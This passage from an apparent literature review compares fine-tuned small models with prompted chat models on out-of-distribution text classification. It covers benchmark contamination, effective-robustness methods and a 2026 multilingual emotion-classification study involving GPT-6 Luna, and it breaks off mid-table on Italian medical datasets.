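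For the OOD test, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five rules of the grammar, so that, for example, a rule that had produced "1 2 3" now produced "1 3 2". Fine-tuning and in-context learning did about equally well, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. This is closer to a concept shift than to a change of source, because even a model that had learned the first grammar perfectly would be wrong about the changed rules, and neither method could have learned the new rules from the old examples.

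Ghosh and colleagues also ran a more ordinary test on MNLI, where the models learned from some genres and were tested on others. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning both ID and OOD, in line with Mosbach and colleagues' results. Ghosh and colleagues distrust this result because some of the models may have seen MNLI during pretraining. They still recommend in-context learning for OOD use, but neither the MNLI result nor the tie on artificial languages supports that recommendation.

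They also object that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned for only two to five passes through the data. That is common practice with a training set as large as SQuAD, so it is unlikely to explain why the fine-tuned models were less robust.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, reached the opposite result on a different kind of problem. They taught Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested whether it could infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. In-context learning worked better than fine-tuning on such reversals and on simple syllogisms. The gap was widest on a dataset of fictional celebrities. When fine-tuned on text that gave each name before its description, the model almost never picked the right name for a description, but it was nearly always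 right when the whole dataset was in its prompt instead.

These tests measure whether a model can draw conclusions from facts it has just learned. In a sentiment or inference task, the model instead has to apply a labelling rule to new texts, and no fact in the training data contains the answer. The result therefore doesn't contradict Mosbach and colleagues. Lampinen and colleagues also partly fixed the weakness by having the model write out inferences from the training data and adding them to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then matched or beat in-context learning on many of the tests.

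### Size and pretraining data

Other experiments keep the training method fixed and change the model. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested whether models that need fewer labelled examples to reach a given ID score do better OOD. They might, because they have less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of those examples. The researchers fine-tuned models on training subsets of different sizes and compared OOD scores at equal ID scores.

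| Change | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning BERT-base with a prompt instead of a new head | More robust, with under about 1,000 examples | More robust, with under about 130 examples | Not tested |
| Larger BERT models | Little change | More robust | Little change |
| RoBERTa pretrained on up to 100 times more text | More robust | More robust | Little change |

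All three changes reduced the number of labelled examples a model needed, but only some made it more robust. There were also exceptions to the average results. When the team trained models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, larger BERT models improved on SST-2 but not on IMDb, so their effective robustness fell. Liu and colleagues attribute this to IMDb's longer reviews. Better pretraining seems to overcome the problem, because ELECTRA-large scores 94.87 on IMDb after the same kind of training.

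Liu and colleagues also tested BERT-base and the much larger text-davinci-001, both zero-shot, on natural language inference and sentiment. At the same in-distribution score, neither was more robust than BERT-base fine-tuned with a prompt. The zero-shot advantage that Awadalla and colleagues found in question answering may therefore not extend to classification.

Size can also matter for in-context learning. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave four OpenAI models 32 solved examples from one film-review dataset and tested them on another. They replaced the labels "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", so that the models had to work out the labels' meaning from the examples. OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes, but they probably increase from left to right.

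| Examples | Test | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

The two smaller models lost between 26 and 36 points, and the two larger ones lost at most 4. Each score comes from only 100 test items, but the difference between the pairs is far too large to be chance. The shift was very mild, however, since SST-2's sentences come from an earlier collection of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The experiment shows that weak in-context learners can fail after even a small shift, but it provides little evidence about how large models handle a large shift, or how either kind of model would do with ordinary labels.

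An experiment outside language understanding shows the effect of size after fine-tuning more clearly. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) covers models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. After fine-tuning, the larger models' advantage almost disappeared on the ID data (0.014 to 0.026 on the paper's error scale) but remained between 0.104 and 0.172 on experiments the models had not seen. If the same is true of language tasks, ID scores would understate the benefit of fine-tuning a larger model. This is consistent with the BOSS results, in which T5-3B beat the smaller reference model on most OOD sets.

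### Fine-tuned models that lose almost nothing

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* tests 19 fine-tuned models, from T5-small with 60 million parameters to OPT with 13 billion, on 101 pairs of training and test sets from recent papers. For 14 of the pairs with an ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) test, at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3% OOD. In most of these cases, a small model was enough.

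The 14 successful pairs reflect the best of 19 models, so a developer who picked one model in advance could do worse. Most of the paraphrase and fact-checking pairs still caused larger drops. In reading comprehension, no model with an F1 score above 90 had a similar OOD score.

The paper also tests Mistral-7B with a few examples in its prompt. On natural language inference, its in-distribution accuracy was below 70% and its out-of-distribution accuracy was similarly low, so the small drop between them is not a reason to prefer it.

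Mosbach and colleagues used only the word-overlap part of HANS, which is the easiest part for well-trained models. Among models with at least 85% ID accuracy, the best score was 98.9% on that part, compared with about 71% and 70% on the other two. Mosbach and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuned models can generalise might have been weaker if they had used all of HANS.

### Dividing the gap on inference

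The experiments above vary either the model or the training method. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, so both effects can be estimated on the same tests. They fine-tuned three encoders on the full training set of SNLI, an inference dataset built from image captions. They also tested two chat models, first with a few examples in the prompt and then after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI examples, less than 2% of the full set.

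The team divided the out-of-distribution tests into six challenge sets and five standard sets. The challenge sets include WANLI and the three rounds of ANLI. The standard sets include SciTail and both sections of MNLI. DeBERTa-large was the best of the encoders.

| Model | Method | SNLI (ID) | Challenge sets | Standard sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 93.13 | 48.42 | 79.52 |
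| GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted | 85.02 | 64.75 | 83.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fine-tuned | 92.61 | 65.90 | 81.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Prompted | 82.39 | 76.85 | 79.15 |

On the challenge sets, prompted GPT-4o-mini beats DeBERTa-large by 16.3 points. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini beats it by 11.2, so the change of model accounts for 11.2 points and prompting instead of fine-tuning accounts for the other 5.1. For Gemini, the gap is 28.4 points, with about 17.5 from the change of model and about 11 from prompting. In both cases, roughly two thirds of the advantage remains when the chat model is fine-tuned like DeBERTa-large.

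The models score similarly on the standard sets. Prompted GPT-4o-mini leads DeBERTa-large by 3.5 points, nearly all of it due to prompting, and prompted Gemini trails DeBERTa-large by 0.4 points. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on these sets but raised Gemini's.

The team classed a dataset as a challenge set if fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, which probably exaggerates how much fine-tuning hurt that model. But Gemini's loss was twice as large, even though its scores weren't used to choose the datasets, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

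ANLI, which makes up half of the challenge sets, has the opposite bias, because its writers tried to fool encoders similar to the ones in this experiment. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini leads DeBERTa-large by 15.9 points on ANLI but by only 6.5 on the other three challenge sets. Fine-tuned Gemini leads it by 22.1 and 12.8 points, respectively. On WANLI, all three models score within about two points of each other.

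Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on robust inference. That is reasonable for the hardest tests, but results on the standard sets are a much weaker reason to replace an encoder that already works. The share credited to the model combines the effects of factors such as size, pretraining data and instruction training. It could also include contamination, since a chat model that had seen the test sets might keep some of the benefit after fine-tuning.

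The choice of training examples also matters. Stacey and colleagues improved GPT-4o-mini's results on the challenge sets by replacing some of its 10,000 training examples with more complex ones. They improved its results on the standard sets by adding examples it had written itself. *Whispers of Doubt* describes an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on WANLI instead of an older dataset. Its ID accuracy was only 78.3%, but its accuracy didn't collapse on any of the three parts of HANS.

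## Testing chat models on data they are unlikely to have seen

Most of the OOD tests so far are public datasets that may already be in a chat model's training data. Some researchers therefore use only datasets that appeared after the developer stopped collecting training data. The model is then less likely to have been trained on the test items, but it may still have been trained on similar texts.

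### Flipkart reviews and DDXPlus diagnoses

ChatGPT's training data reportedly ended in 2021, so in February 2023 Wang and colleagues tested it on two datasets released in 2022. Flipkart contains about 205,000 product reviews from an Indian online shop. ChatGPT had no programming interface yet, so the team kept the experiment small by using only the 331 reviews with a length between 150 and 160. DDXPlus contains records of synthetic patients, and the team drew 100 at random and translated them from French. Each record gives the patient's age, gender and first symptom, followed by a doctor's questions and the patient's answers. The model has to pick one of 50 diseases.

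The small models were versions of DeBERTa-large and BART-large fine-tuned on natural language inference. These models can classify texts for tasks they were never trained on. The text becomes the premise, each label becomes a hypothesis such as "this review is positive", and the model picks the label whose hypothesis has the highest entailment score. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models.

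| Model | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned on inference | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| BART-large, fine-tuned on inference | 57.8 | 5.3 |
| Flan-T5 | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| OPT-66B | 44.5 | 0.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT | 60.6 | 20.2 |

ChatGPT and DeBERTa-large tie on Flipkart. With only 331 reviews, each score has a margin of error of at least five points, so the test can't reliably distinguish either model from BART-large, Flan-T5 or text-davinci-003. The scores are far below the 93 to 95 that ELECTRA-large and ChatGPT reached on GLUE-X's version of Flipkart, probably because that version has no neutral reviews. Wang and colleagues say in one place that there are two classes and list three labels in another, but a random baseline of 20 fits three better.

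On DDXPlus, ChatGPT's lead of almost 16 points over DeBERTa-large is too large to be due to chance, although 100 cases are too few to measure it precisely. DeBERTa-large did no better than guessing. ChatGPT's score of 20.2 is still poor, and text-davinci-003 came within a point of it.

Neither result compares ChatGPT with a small model fine-tuned for the task. DeBERTa-large was trained to judge pairs of sentences, not on labelled reviews or diagnoses. DDXPlus covers about 1.3 million synthetic patients, enough to fine-tune a classifier, but the experiment didn't include one. There are also no ID scores, so no model's drop in accuracy can be calculated. The experiment measures how well each model does the task without labelled examples, not how much accuracy it loses when the data shifts.

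*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison on a larger scale, with 22 datasets and newer models. The scores below are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Task | Datasets | DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned on inference | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Nemo (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Topic | 11 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Intent | 3 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
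| Emotion | 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| All | 22 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The chat models' overall lead comes almost entirely from topic classification. On intent classification, where two of the datasets have 59 and 77 labels, they nearly tie with the fine-tuned models. A long list of labels is therefore unlikely to explain DeBERTa-large's failure on DDXPlus by itself. A lack of medical knowledge is a more plausible reason.

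Aarab tested no chat model above 12 billion parameters, so these results provide little evidence about the largest ones. The benchmark also lacks the main advantage of Wang and colleagues' design, because it uses well-known public datasets such as IMDb and Yelp. Aarab excluded models whose documentation lists these datasets as supervised training data, but acknowledges that undocumented overlap may remain.

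### New items and new kinds of text

Wang and colleagues call their datasets "out-of-example", meaning that the specific items should not have been in ChatGPT's training data. They concede that the datasets may not be OOD in the usual sense, since product reviews and medical questions are common on the internet. They still argue that language and products change over time. That shift is real but probably mild over a year or two. A dataset's texts can also be older than its release date. Some of the Flipkart reviews may have been on the shop's website for years before anyone collected them.

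Because OpenAI hasn't disclosed ChatGPT's training data, outside researchers can't show that a test is OOD for it. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, measures how much the training data of open models overlaps with a set of unusual images. It finds that the overlap is mostly below 5% and uses this as indirect evidence about closed models. This inference depends on the assumption that closed models learned from similar data.

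A stricter option is to train a model from scratch on known text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains one on simple children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then adds typos to the test stories, so the typos are OOD for that model. But results from a small model trained only on children's stories aren't enough to determine how ChatGPT handles an unfamiliar kind of text.

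### Test items and task examples in the training data

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) distinguishes two forms of contamination. In test-data contamination, the training data include the test items with their labels, so the model can recall answers. In task contamination, the training data include other labelled examples of the same task. The model can't recall the answers, but it has had some of the training that a fine-tuned small model gets, so its score is not really zero-shot.

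Task contamination can turn a supposed OOD test into an ID test. For example, if OpenAI's training data included labelled QQP pairs, ChatGPT's 70 on QQP should be compared with the 90 of an ELECTRA-large trained on QQP, not with the score of one trained on MRPC.

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models released between 2020 and 2023 on 16 classification datasets, including SST-2, MRPC, QNLI and RTE. In 136 of the 192 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was older than the model's training data, and in 56 it was newer. For each combination, they checked whether the model beat a program that always gives the most common label. Models were much more likely to do so on the older datasets. This doesn't seem to be because the newer datasets are harder, since the accuracy of fine-tuned small models had no relation to a dataset's age.

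They then excluded five of the 56 newer cases because the model could write an example of the task on request. A model beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label by a statistically significant margin in only one of the remaining 51 cases.

That figure is less damaging to ChatGPT than it looks. According to the paper's tables, all five excluded cases involve text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 or gpt-3.5-turbo, which were among the strongest models in the study, and gpt-3.5-turbo is left with just two datasets. Many of the other cases involve open models such as GPT-J and OPT. Even on the older datasets, the open models as a group did only about as well on average as always guessing the most common label. A model's ability to write an example is also weak evidence of contamination, because Li and Flanigan accepted any valid example, not only copies of real ones, and a model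 that understood the instructions could have made one up.

More direct evidence comes from Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built by further training LLaMA on public data. Li and Flanigan searched that data for examples of the tasks and compared each chat model's accuracy with LLaMA's.

| Task | Alpaca's change from LLaMA | Examples in Alpaca's data | Vicuna's change from LLaMA | Examples in Vicuna's data |
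|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | +14.6 | 8 | −1.0 | none |
| RTE | +3.1 | none | +10.6 | 33 |
| QNLI | −0.4 | none | +10.0 | 28 |
| MRPC | −0.7 | none | −8.0 | none |

On these four GLUE tasks, only the models with task examples gained ten points or more. But accuracy also changed a lot on some tasks for which the models had no examples. Alpaca gained 24 points on one of the newer datasets, and Vicuna lost 23 on a small inference dataset. These results suggest that a few dozen examples can affect accuracy, but they don't establish by how much.

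*Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) argues that contamination may not be a serious concern in its experiments, because zero-shot models scored lower than fully trained ones on everything except sentiment. This is a good reason to trust the fine-tuned models' wins, since contamination would normally have helped the zero-shot models. The same reasoning supports ELECTRA-large's leads on most GLUE-X tasks, but it doesn't rule out contamination as an explanation for a chat model's wins, such as those in BOSS. A chat model's drop from ID to OOD data is harder to interpret than its scores, because contamination of the ID test makes the drop look larger, while contamination of the OOD test makes it look smaller.

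### Training cutoffs of current models

The same before-and-after design is harder to use now. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists the data cutoffs that developers state. Anthropic's current models and xAI's Grok 4.7 have data up to June 2026, so a test set from after the cutoff can cover only a few months. DeepSeek and Qwen state no cutoff in the sources the paper examined. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that new benchmarks also spread quickly into code repositories, forums and derivative datasets. MNLI is older than all of these models, so their recent zero-shot scores on it can't show how they would handle an unseen inference dataset.

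Recent models can be much more accurate on test questions whose answers may have been in their training data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tests GPT, Claude and Gemini models on questions about events settled before or after a model's cutoff. Accuracy was higher on the earlier questions by 5 points for GPT-5.4 Mini and by 26 points for Claude Sonnet. On questions settled after the cutoff, the gap between cloud-based and locally run models shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%. These figures don't transfer to sentiment or inference, because news reports give the outcomes of events but seldom state the correct label for a review.

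Differences in difficulty can also distort the comparison. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on competition problems from before its cutoff. All the models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but results for two other competitions were mixed or reversed. Li and Flanigan's check with fine-tuned models was a way to rule out differences in difficulty, and it is worth repeating with current datasets.

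### How much exposure changes a score

Finding a test item in the training data doesn't show whether it affected the score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect by controlling which answers each model saw in training. He wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and chose the correct answer arbitrarily so that no model could work it out. He then trained two versions of each model, giving each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that exactly one version had seen the answer to any given task.

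Including benchmark answers in the training data raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points for Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, from a baseline of about 25%. The gains remained when Singh paraphrased the tasks, so rewording a benchmark doesn't remove the problem. But the models still got most of the exposed tasks wrong, even though each answer appeared 64 times in the training data, in two formats.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found such duplicates for every problem in one programming benchmark and 76% of the problems in another. The best single filter from a published method removed only 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

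They also fine-tuned models on reworded versions of half of a reasoning benchmark. At a realistic rate of about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items, accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. In experiments with heavier contamination, accuracy on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. Something similar happens when a small model is fine-tuned on a narrow dataset and then tested on a different one.

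Both experiments used programming or reasoning problems. Of the earlier studies that Spiesberger and colleagues list, only Magar and Schwartz (2022) measured contamination on SST-2 and SNLI, using a model of about 300 million parameters. The size of the effect on GLUE-type tasks in current chat models is still unknown.

### Comparing models with different training data

Effective robustness depends on an ID test, but a test that is ID for one model may not be ID for another. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed this problem by comparing image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a labelled collection, with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos. Each group looked more robust when the ID test came from the other group's training source. It scored lower than the other group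 on that test, so the formula predicted too low an OOD score for it.

Their solution is to predict the OOD score from both ID tests at once:

logit(predicted OOD score) = w₁ × logit(ID score 1) + w₂ × logit(ID score 2) + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from a regression over many models, some trained on mixtures of the two sources. In a second comparison, models trained on LAION, a collection of images and captions from the web, had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points when ImageNet was the only ID test and zero when there were two ID tests.

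GPT-3.5's effective robustness of about 6 points on GLUE-X could have the same cause. The prediction its score was compared with came from models fine-tuned on GLUE, while GPT-3.5 had only one example per label to learn each dataset's conventions from. Checking this would require a second in-distribution test that matches GPT-3.5's training data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs full knowledge of the training distributions, so nobody outside OpenAI could apply it here.

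Another proposal is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models on a knowledge test and a set of mathematics problems. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 led older ones by 7 points on the first and 19 on the second. Both gaps disappeared after the team fine-tuned all the models this way. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend this step for benchmarks in general.

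Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on SNLI, the same dataset they had used to fine-tune DeBERTa-large. The chat models kept about two thirds of their lead on the hard inference sets, so unequal familiarity with the task format probably doesn't explain all of the lead. However, fine-tuning requires labelled data and doesn't erase test items the models may have memorised.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) reduce that requirement to a single labelled example. Their method then trains the model on the unlabelled test questions, rewarding answers that match the majority of its own attempts. On a benchmark of hospital diagnoses, models without chat training scored poorly at first but reached accuracy comparable to doctors' after this preparation. Low zero-shot scores on an unfamiliar medical task, such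 as the DDXPlus scores, may therefore understate what a model can do.

### Exposure as an advantage

A developer who needs to sort product reviews may not care whether a chat model does well because it is robust or because it was trained on millions of reviews. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue similarly that training on the test task is acceptable or at least unavoidable: "What's an unfair advantage for some may be the feature of others." Some exposure is deliberate. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes selecting pretraining documents for their similarity to benchmark examples.

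The argument is sound for broad exposure to a kind of text, and for labelled examples from a task that follows the same conventions as the developer's own. It fails for memorised test items, which raise the benchmark score without helping on new text. Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest that practice on one benchmark may not help on a similar task from another source. A public benchmark score combines these effects, so it can overstate how useful a chat model will be even if most of the model's exposure is helpful.

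A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing both kinds of model on recent, unpublished texts from the intended source. With 400 labelled texts and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 4 points, small enough to detect gaps as large as many of those in GLUE-X and BOSS. The developer would not need to know whether the texts were OOD for a model with undisclosed training data, though the test would not explain why one model did better.

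## Emotion classification in 2026: encoders trained on the same or another dataset against GPT-6 Luna

GLUE-X and BOSS compare small models with chat models from 2023. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in October and November 2026 with current systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They tested each small model twice on the same texts, once after training it on the target dataset and once after training it on a different one.

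### The training and test grid

The task is to label a social-media post as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Piccolo and colleagues used ten public datasets of tweets, Reddit and Facebook posts, and online comments in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. They removed posts labelled with more than one of the four emotions, which left 12,633 test texts. The scores below are macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

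The small models are two encoders built on XLM-R base, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa with under 300 million parameters. Both had already been trained to recognise emotions, the tabularisai encoder on synthetic texts in 23 languages and XLM-EMO on real datasets in 19. The team gave each encoder a new classification head, fine-tuned it separately on each dataset with three random seeds, and tested every resulting model on all the datasets. XLM-EMO's original training data included SemEval-2018, so the comparisons for XLM-EMO exclude the two SemEval test sets.

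In the resulting grid, an encoder's ID score on a dataset comes from the models trained on that dataset, and its OOD score is the average score of the models trained on the others. For example, tabularisai scores 80.9 on EMit, a set of Italian tweets, when trained on EMit, and averages 61.1 when trained on one of the other nine datasets. Both scores use the same test tweets, so harder OOD texts can't explain the difference.

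Five systems did the task zero-shot. Two are chat models, GPT-6 Luna and the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B. The other three are decision models, which take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. One of them, OpenAI Decisions, runs on GPT-6 Luna.

Each system answered four versions of the question (for example, "Which emotion best describes this comment?"), and each version listed the four emotions in a different order. The instructions were in Italian whatever the language of the post. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning switched off.

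To compare two systems, the team drew 10,000 random resamples of the test texts, scored both systems on each one, and calculated the difference. They called the systems equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the average difference lay entirely within two points of zero. Otherwise, they called the systems different if the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the result inconclusive if it wasn't. This avoids treating a lack of significance as proof that two systems are equally good.

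### Results by dataset

| Test set | Training texts | GPT-6 Luna | tabularisai, ID | tabularisai, OOD | XLM-EMO, ID | XLM-EMO, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHTER (German, Reddit) | 1,388 | 85.4 | 71.2 | 56.0 | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| EMit (Italian, tweets) | 1,432 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 61.1 | 79.1 | 72.5 |
| EmoEvent (English, tweets) | 1,995 | 78.9 | 76.4 | 62.3 | 77.9 | 70.7 |
| EmoEvent (Spanish, tweets) | 2,569 | 79.6 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 81.7 | 76.0 |
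| GoEmotions (English, Reddit) | 24,802 | 56.3 | 77.8 | 51.7 | 77.0 | 60.6 |
| MultiEmotions-It (Italian, comments) | 1,305 | 58.9 | 57.5 | 47.8 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| SemEval-2018 (English, tweets) | 4,257 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 63.2 | – | – |
| SemEval-2018 (Spanish, tweets) | 2,368 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 61.0 | – | – |
| Universal Joy (German, Facebook) | 3,532 | 50.2 | 51.2 | 40.8 | 55.2 | 43.1 |
| Universal Joy (French, Facebook) | 3,800 | 52.9 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 54.9 | 45.4 |
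| Average of all ten | | 70.6 | 71.7 | 55.3 | – | – |
| Average without SemEval | | 68.0 | 69.4 | 53.6 | 69.0 | 59.6 |

GPT-6 Luna averages about one point below either encoder, tabularisai or XLM-EMO, when the encoder is trained on the target dataset. When the encoders are trained on another dataset, GPT-6 Luna averages 15.3 points above tabularisai and 8.5 above XLM-EMO. Two of the decision models, Jev (70.8) and OpenAI Decisions (70.7), score almost the same as GPT-6 Luna. Strands Decider 2B averages 66.9 and Qwen3.5-2B 57.1, so not every zero-shot system reaches this level.

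The one-point average gap includes two large differences in opposite directions. GPT-6 Luna trails tabularisai trained on the target dataset by 21.5 points on GoEmotions and leads it by 14.2 on BRIGHTER. On the other eight test sets, it trails by an average of 0.4 points, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Fine-tuning wins by up to 22 points on single datasets, while the largest zero-shot lead is 16 points, although the paper's abstract gives the 22-point maximum for both approaches.

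GoEmotions has nearly six times as much training data as the next largest dataset, which may be why fine-tuning did so well on it. Piccolo and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that the dataset's "joy" label covers many positive emotions and doesn't match the everyday meaning of the word. The Jev decision model labelled 306 of the 2,034 joy texts as anger, compared with 126 for the fine-tuned encoder.

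The scores for each emotion show how such errors affect macro-F1:

| GoEmotions class | Test texts | GPT-6 Luna, F1 | tabularisai, ID, F1 | Contribution to the gap in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 2,034 | 81 | 93 | 3.0 |
| Sadness | 320 | 48 | 69 | 5.3 |
| Anger | 661 | 62 | 77 | 3.8 |
| Fear | 89 | 34 | 72 | 9.5 |

Fear makes up 3% of the texts but accounts for 44% of the gap. Joy texts mislabeled as fear count as false positives for fear, and with only 89 real fear texts, a few dozen such errors are enough to sharply lower the score for fear.

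GPT-6 Luna's result on GoEmotions is probably not due to a lack of ability, because Qwen3.5-2B, the weakest system on average, beats it with a score of 58.8. The public version of XLM-EMO scores 65.9 without further training, though its original training data included 2,000 GoEmotions texts translated into Hindi, which may have helped.

The encoders had only 1,388 training texts on BRIGHTER, but that can't fully explain their low scores, because they kept up with GPT-6 Luna on the two Italian datasets with about as few. Across the ten datasets, fine-tuning tends to do better against GPT-6 Luna when it has more training texts (rank correlation 0.81, or 0.73 without GoEmotions). But larger datasets may differ from smaller ones in other ways, so testing this properly would mean training on different amounts of the same data.

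### How certain the one-point gap is

The 90% interval for GPT-6 Luna against tabularisai trained on the target dataset runs from 4.0 points behind to 0.5 ahead. Across the three leading zero-shot systems and both encoders, the data can't rule out a deficit of 4 to 5 points, so the result is inconclusive. This was almost inevitable because the intervals in these comparisons are at least 4.5 points wide, and the equivalence test requires them to fit within a 4-point band.

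Much of the uncertainty comes from three fear texts, one in the German Universal Joy test set and two in the French. Neither GPT-6 Luna nor any encoder trained on these datasets recognised them. A fear score of zero limits macro-F1 to 75, so the result changes considerably depending on whether a resample includes these texts. Without the two Universal Joy sets, GPT-6 Luna trails by 0.5 points, with an interval from 2.8 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

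The average over ten datasets poorly predicts the result on any one of them. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that on a new dataset, GPT-6 Luna could score from 24 points below to 21 points above an encoder trained on that dataset.

The analysis was not preregistered. The plan was written after every system's average score was known but before any paired test was run, and the three "leading" systems were chosen from the same results. That choice probably had little effect, since the three are within 0.2 points of each other and almost four points ahead of the next system. Contamination is harder to dismiss because all ten datasets are public. GPT-6 Luna's low score on GoEmotions suggests that it had not memorised that dataset's labels, but the other datasets could still have been in its training data.

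The task may also suit zero-shot systems because it has only four broad emotions. Piccolo and colleagues note that earlier studies, which often used finer categories and older models, found larger gaps in favour of fine-tuning.

Prompt wording had little effect on the best systems. GPT-6 Luna's scores on the four versions of the question had an average standard deviation of 1.3 points, and writing the instructions in the language of the post changed its average by less than a point. Qwen3.5-2B's standard deviation was 7.3 points, and it picked the first emotion on the list about a third of the time instead of a quarter.

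### Reusing an encoder from another dataset

When trained on another dataset instead of the target, tabularisai loses 16.3 points, or 23% of its score, and XLM-EMO loses 9.5 points, or 14%. The typical loss in GLUE-X, 20%, is between the two.

GPT-6 Luna significantly outperforms the reused encoder tabularisai on nine of ten test sets. It significantly outperforms XLM-EMO, another reused encoder, on only two of eight, and loses to it on GoEmotions. Its average advantage over XLM-EMO may therefore not extend to new datasets.

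Some of the "other" training sets are the same corpus in another language, such as Spanish EmoEvent for a test on English EmoEvent. These pairings should favour the encoders, but they are only 6 of the 90 for tabularisai and 4 of the 56 for XLM-EMO, so they have little effect on the averages.

A well-chosen training set matters more. If each encoder is trained on whichever other dataset gives the best result on the test set, GPT-6 Luna's lead shrinks to 7.0 points over tabularisai and 4.9 over XLM-EMO. The best dataset is often the same corpus in another language. A developer would need labelled texts from the target source to identify it, and could train on those texts instead.

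A developer with no labelled target data could also use a public emotion model unchanged. XLM-EMO averages 61.6 this way, two points more than after further training on another dataset. The further training evidently undid some of what the model had learned from many sources, because the new data was narrow. GPT-6 Luna beats the unchanged model by 6.4 points, which is a fairer estimate of its practical advantage than the 8 to 15 points in the main comparison. The tabularisai model, originally trained only on synthetic texts, improved from 52.5 to 55.3 after further training on real texts from another dataset.

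Both encoders are fairly small. In GLUE-X, larger versions of the same model did better on out-of-distribution data, so a larger multilingual encoder might reduce GPT-6 Luna's lead further.

### Fine-tuned models on unseen Italian medical data

In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned generative models of 1.0 to 1.7 billion parameters, slightly larger than the small models discussed so far. They trained each model on 14 Italian medical tasks at once, including entity recognition, question answering and filling in clinical forms. On in-distribution tests, their best model, based on Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 63.9, while Qwen3-32B with four solved examples in its prompt averaged 54.7.

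The ranking reversed on six datasets that were not used for fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B averaged 61.7 and the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B averaged 39.3, although fine-tuning had raised the small model's average by 6.1 points.

| Unseen dataset | Relation to the training data | Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3C, projected version | Same kind of entity in other clinical notes | 32.8 | 53.8 |
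| DisTEMIST | Diseases, with a slightly different definition | 15.7 | 44.7 |
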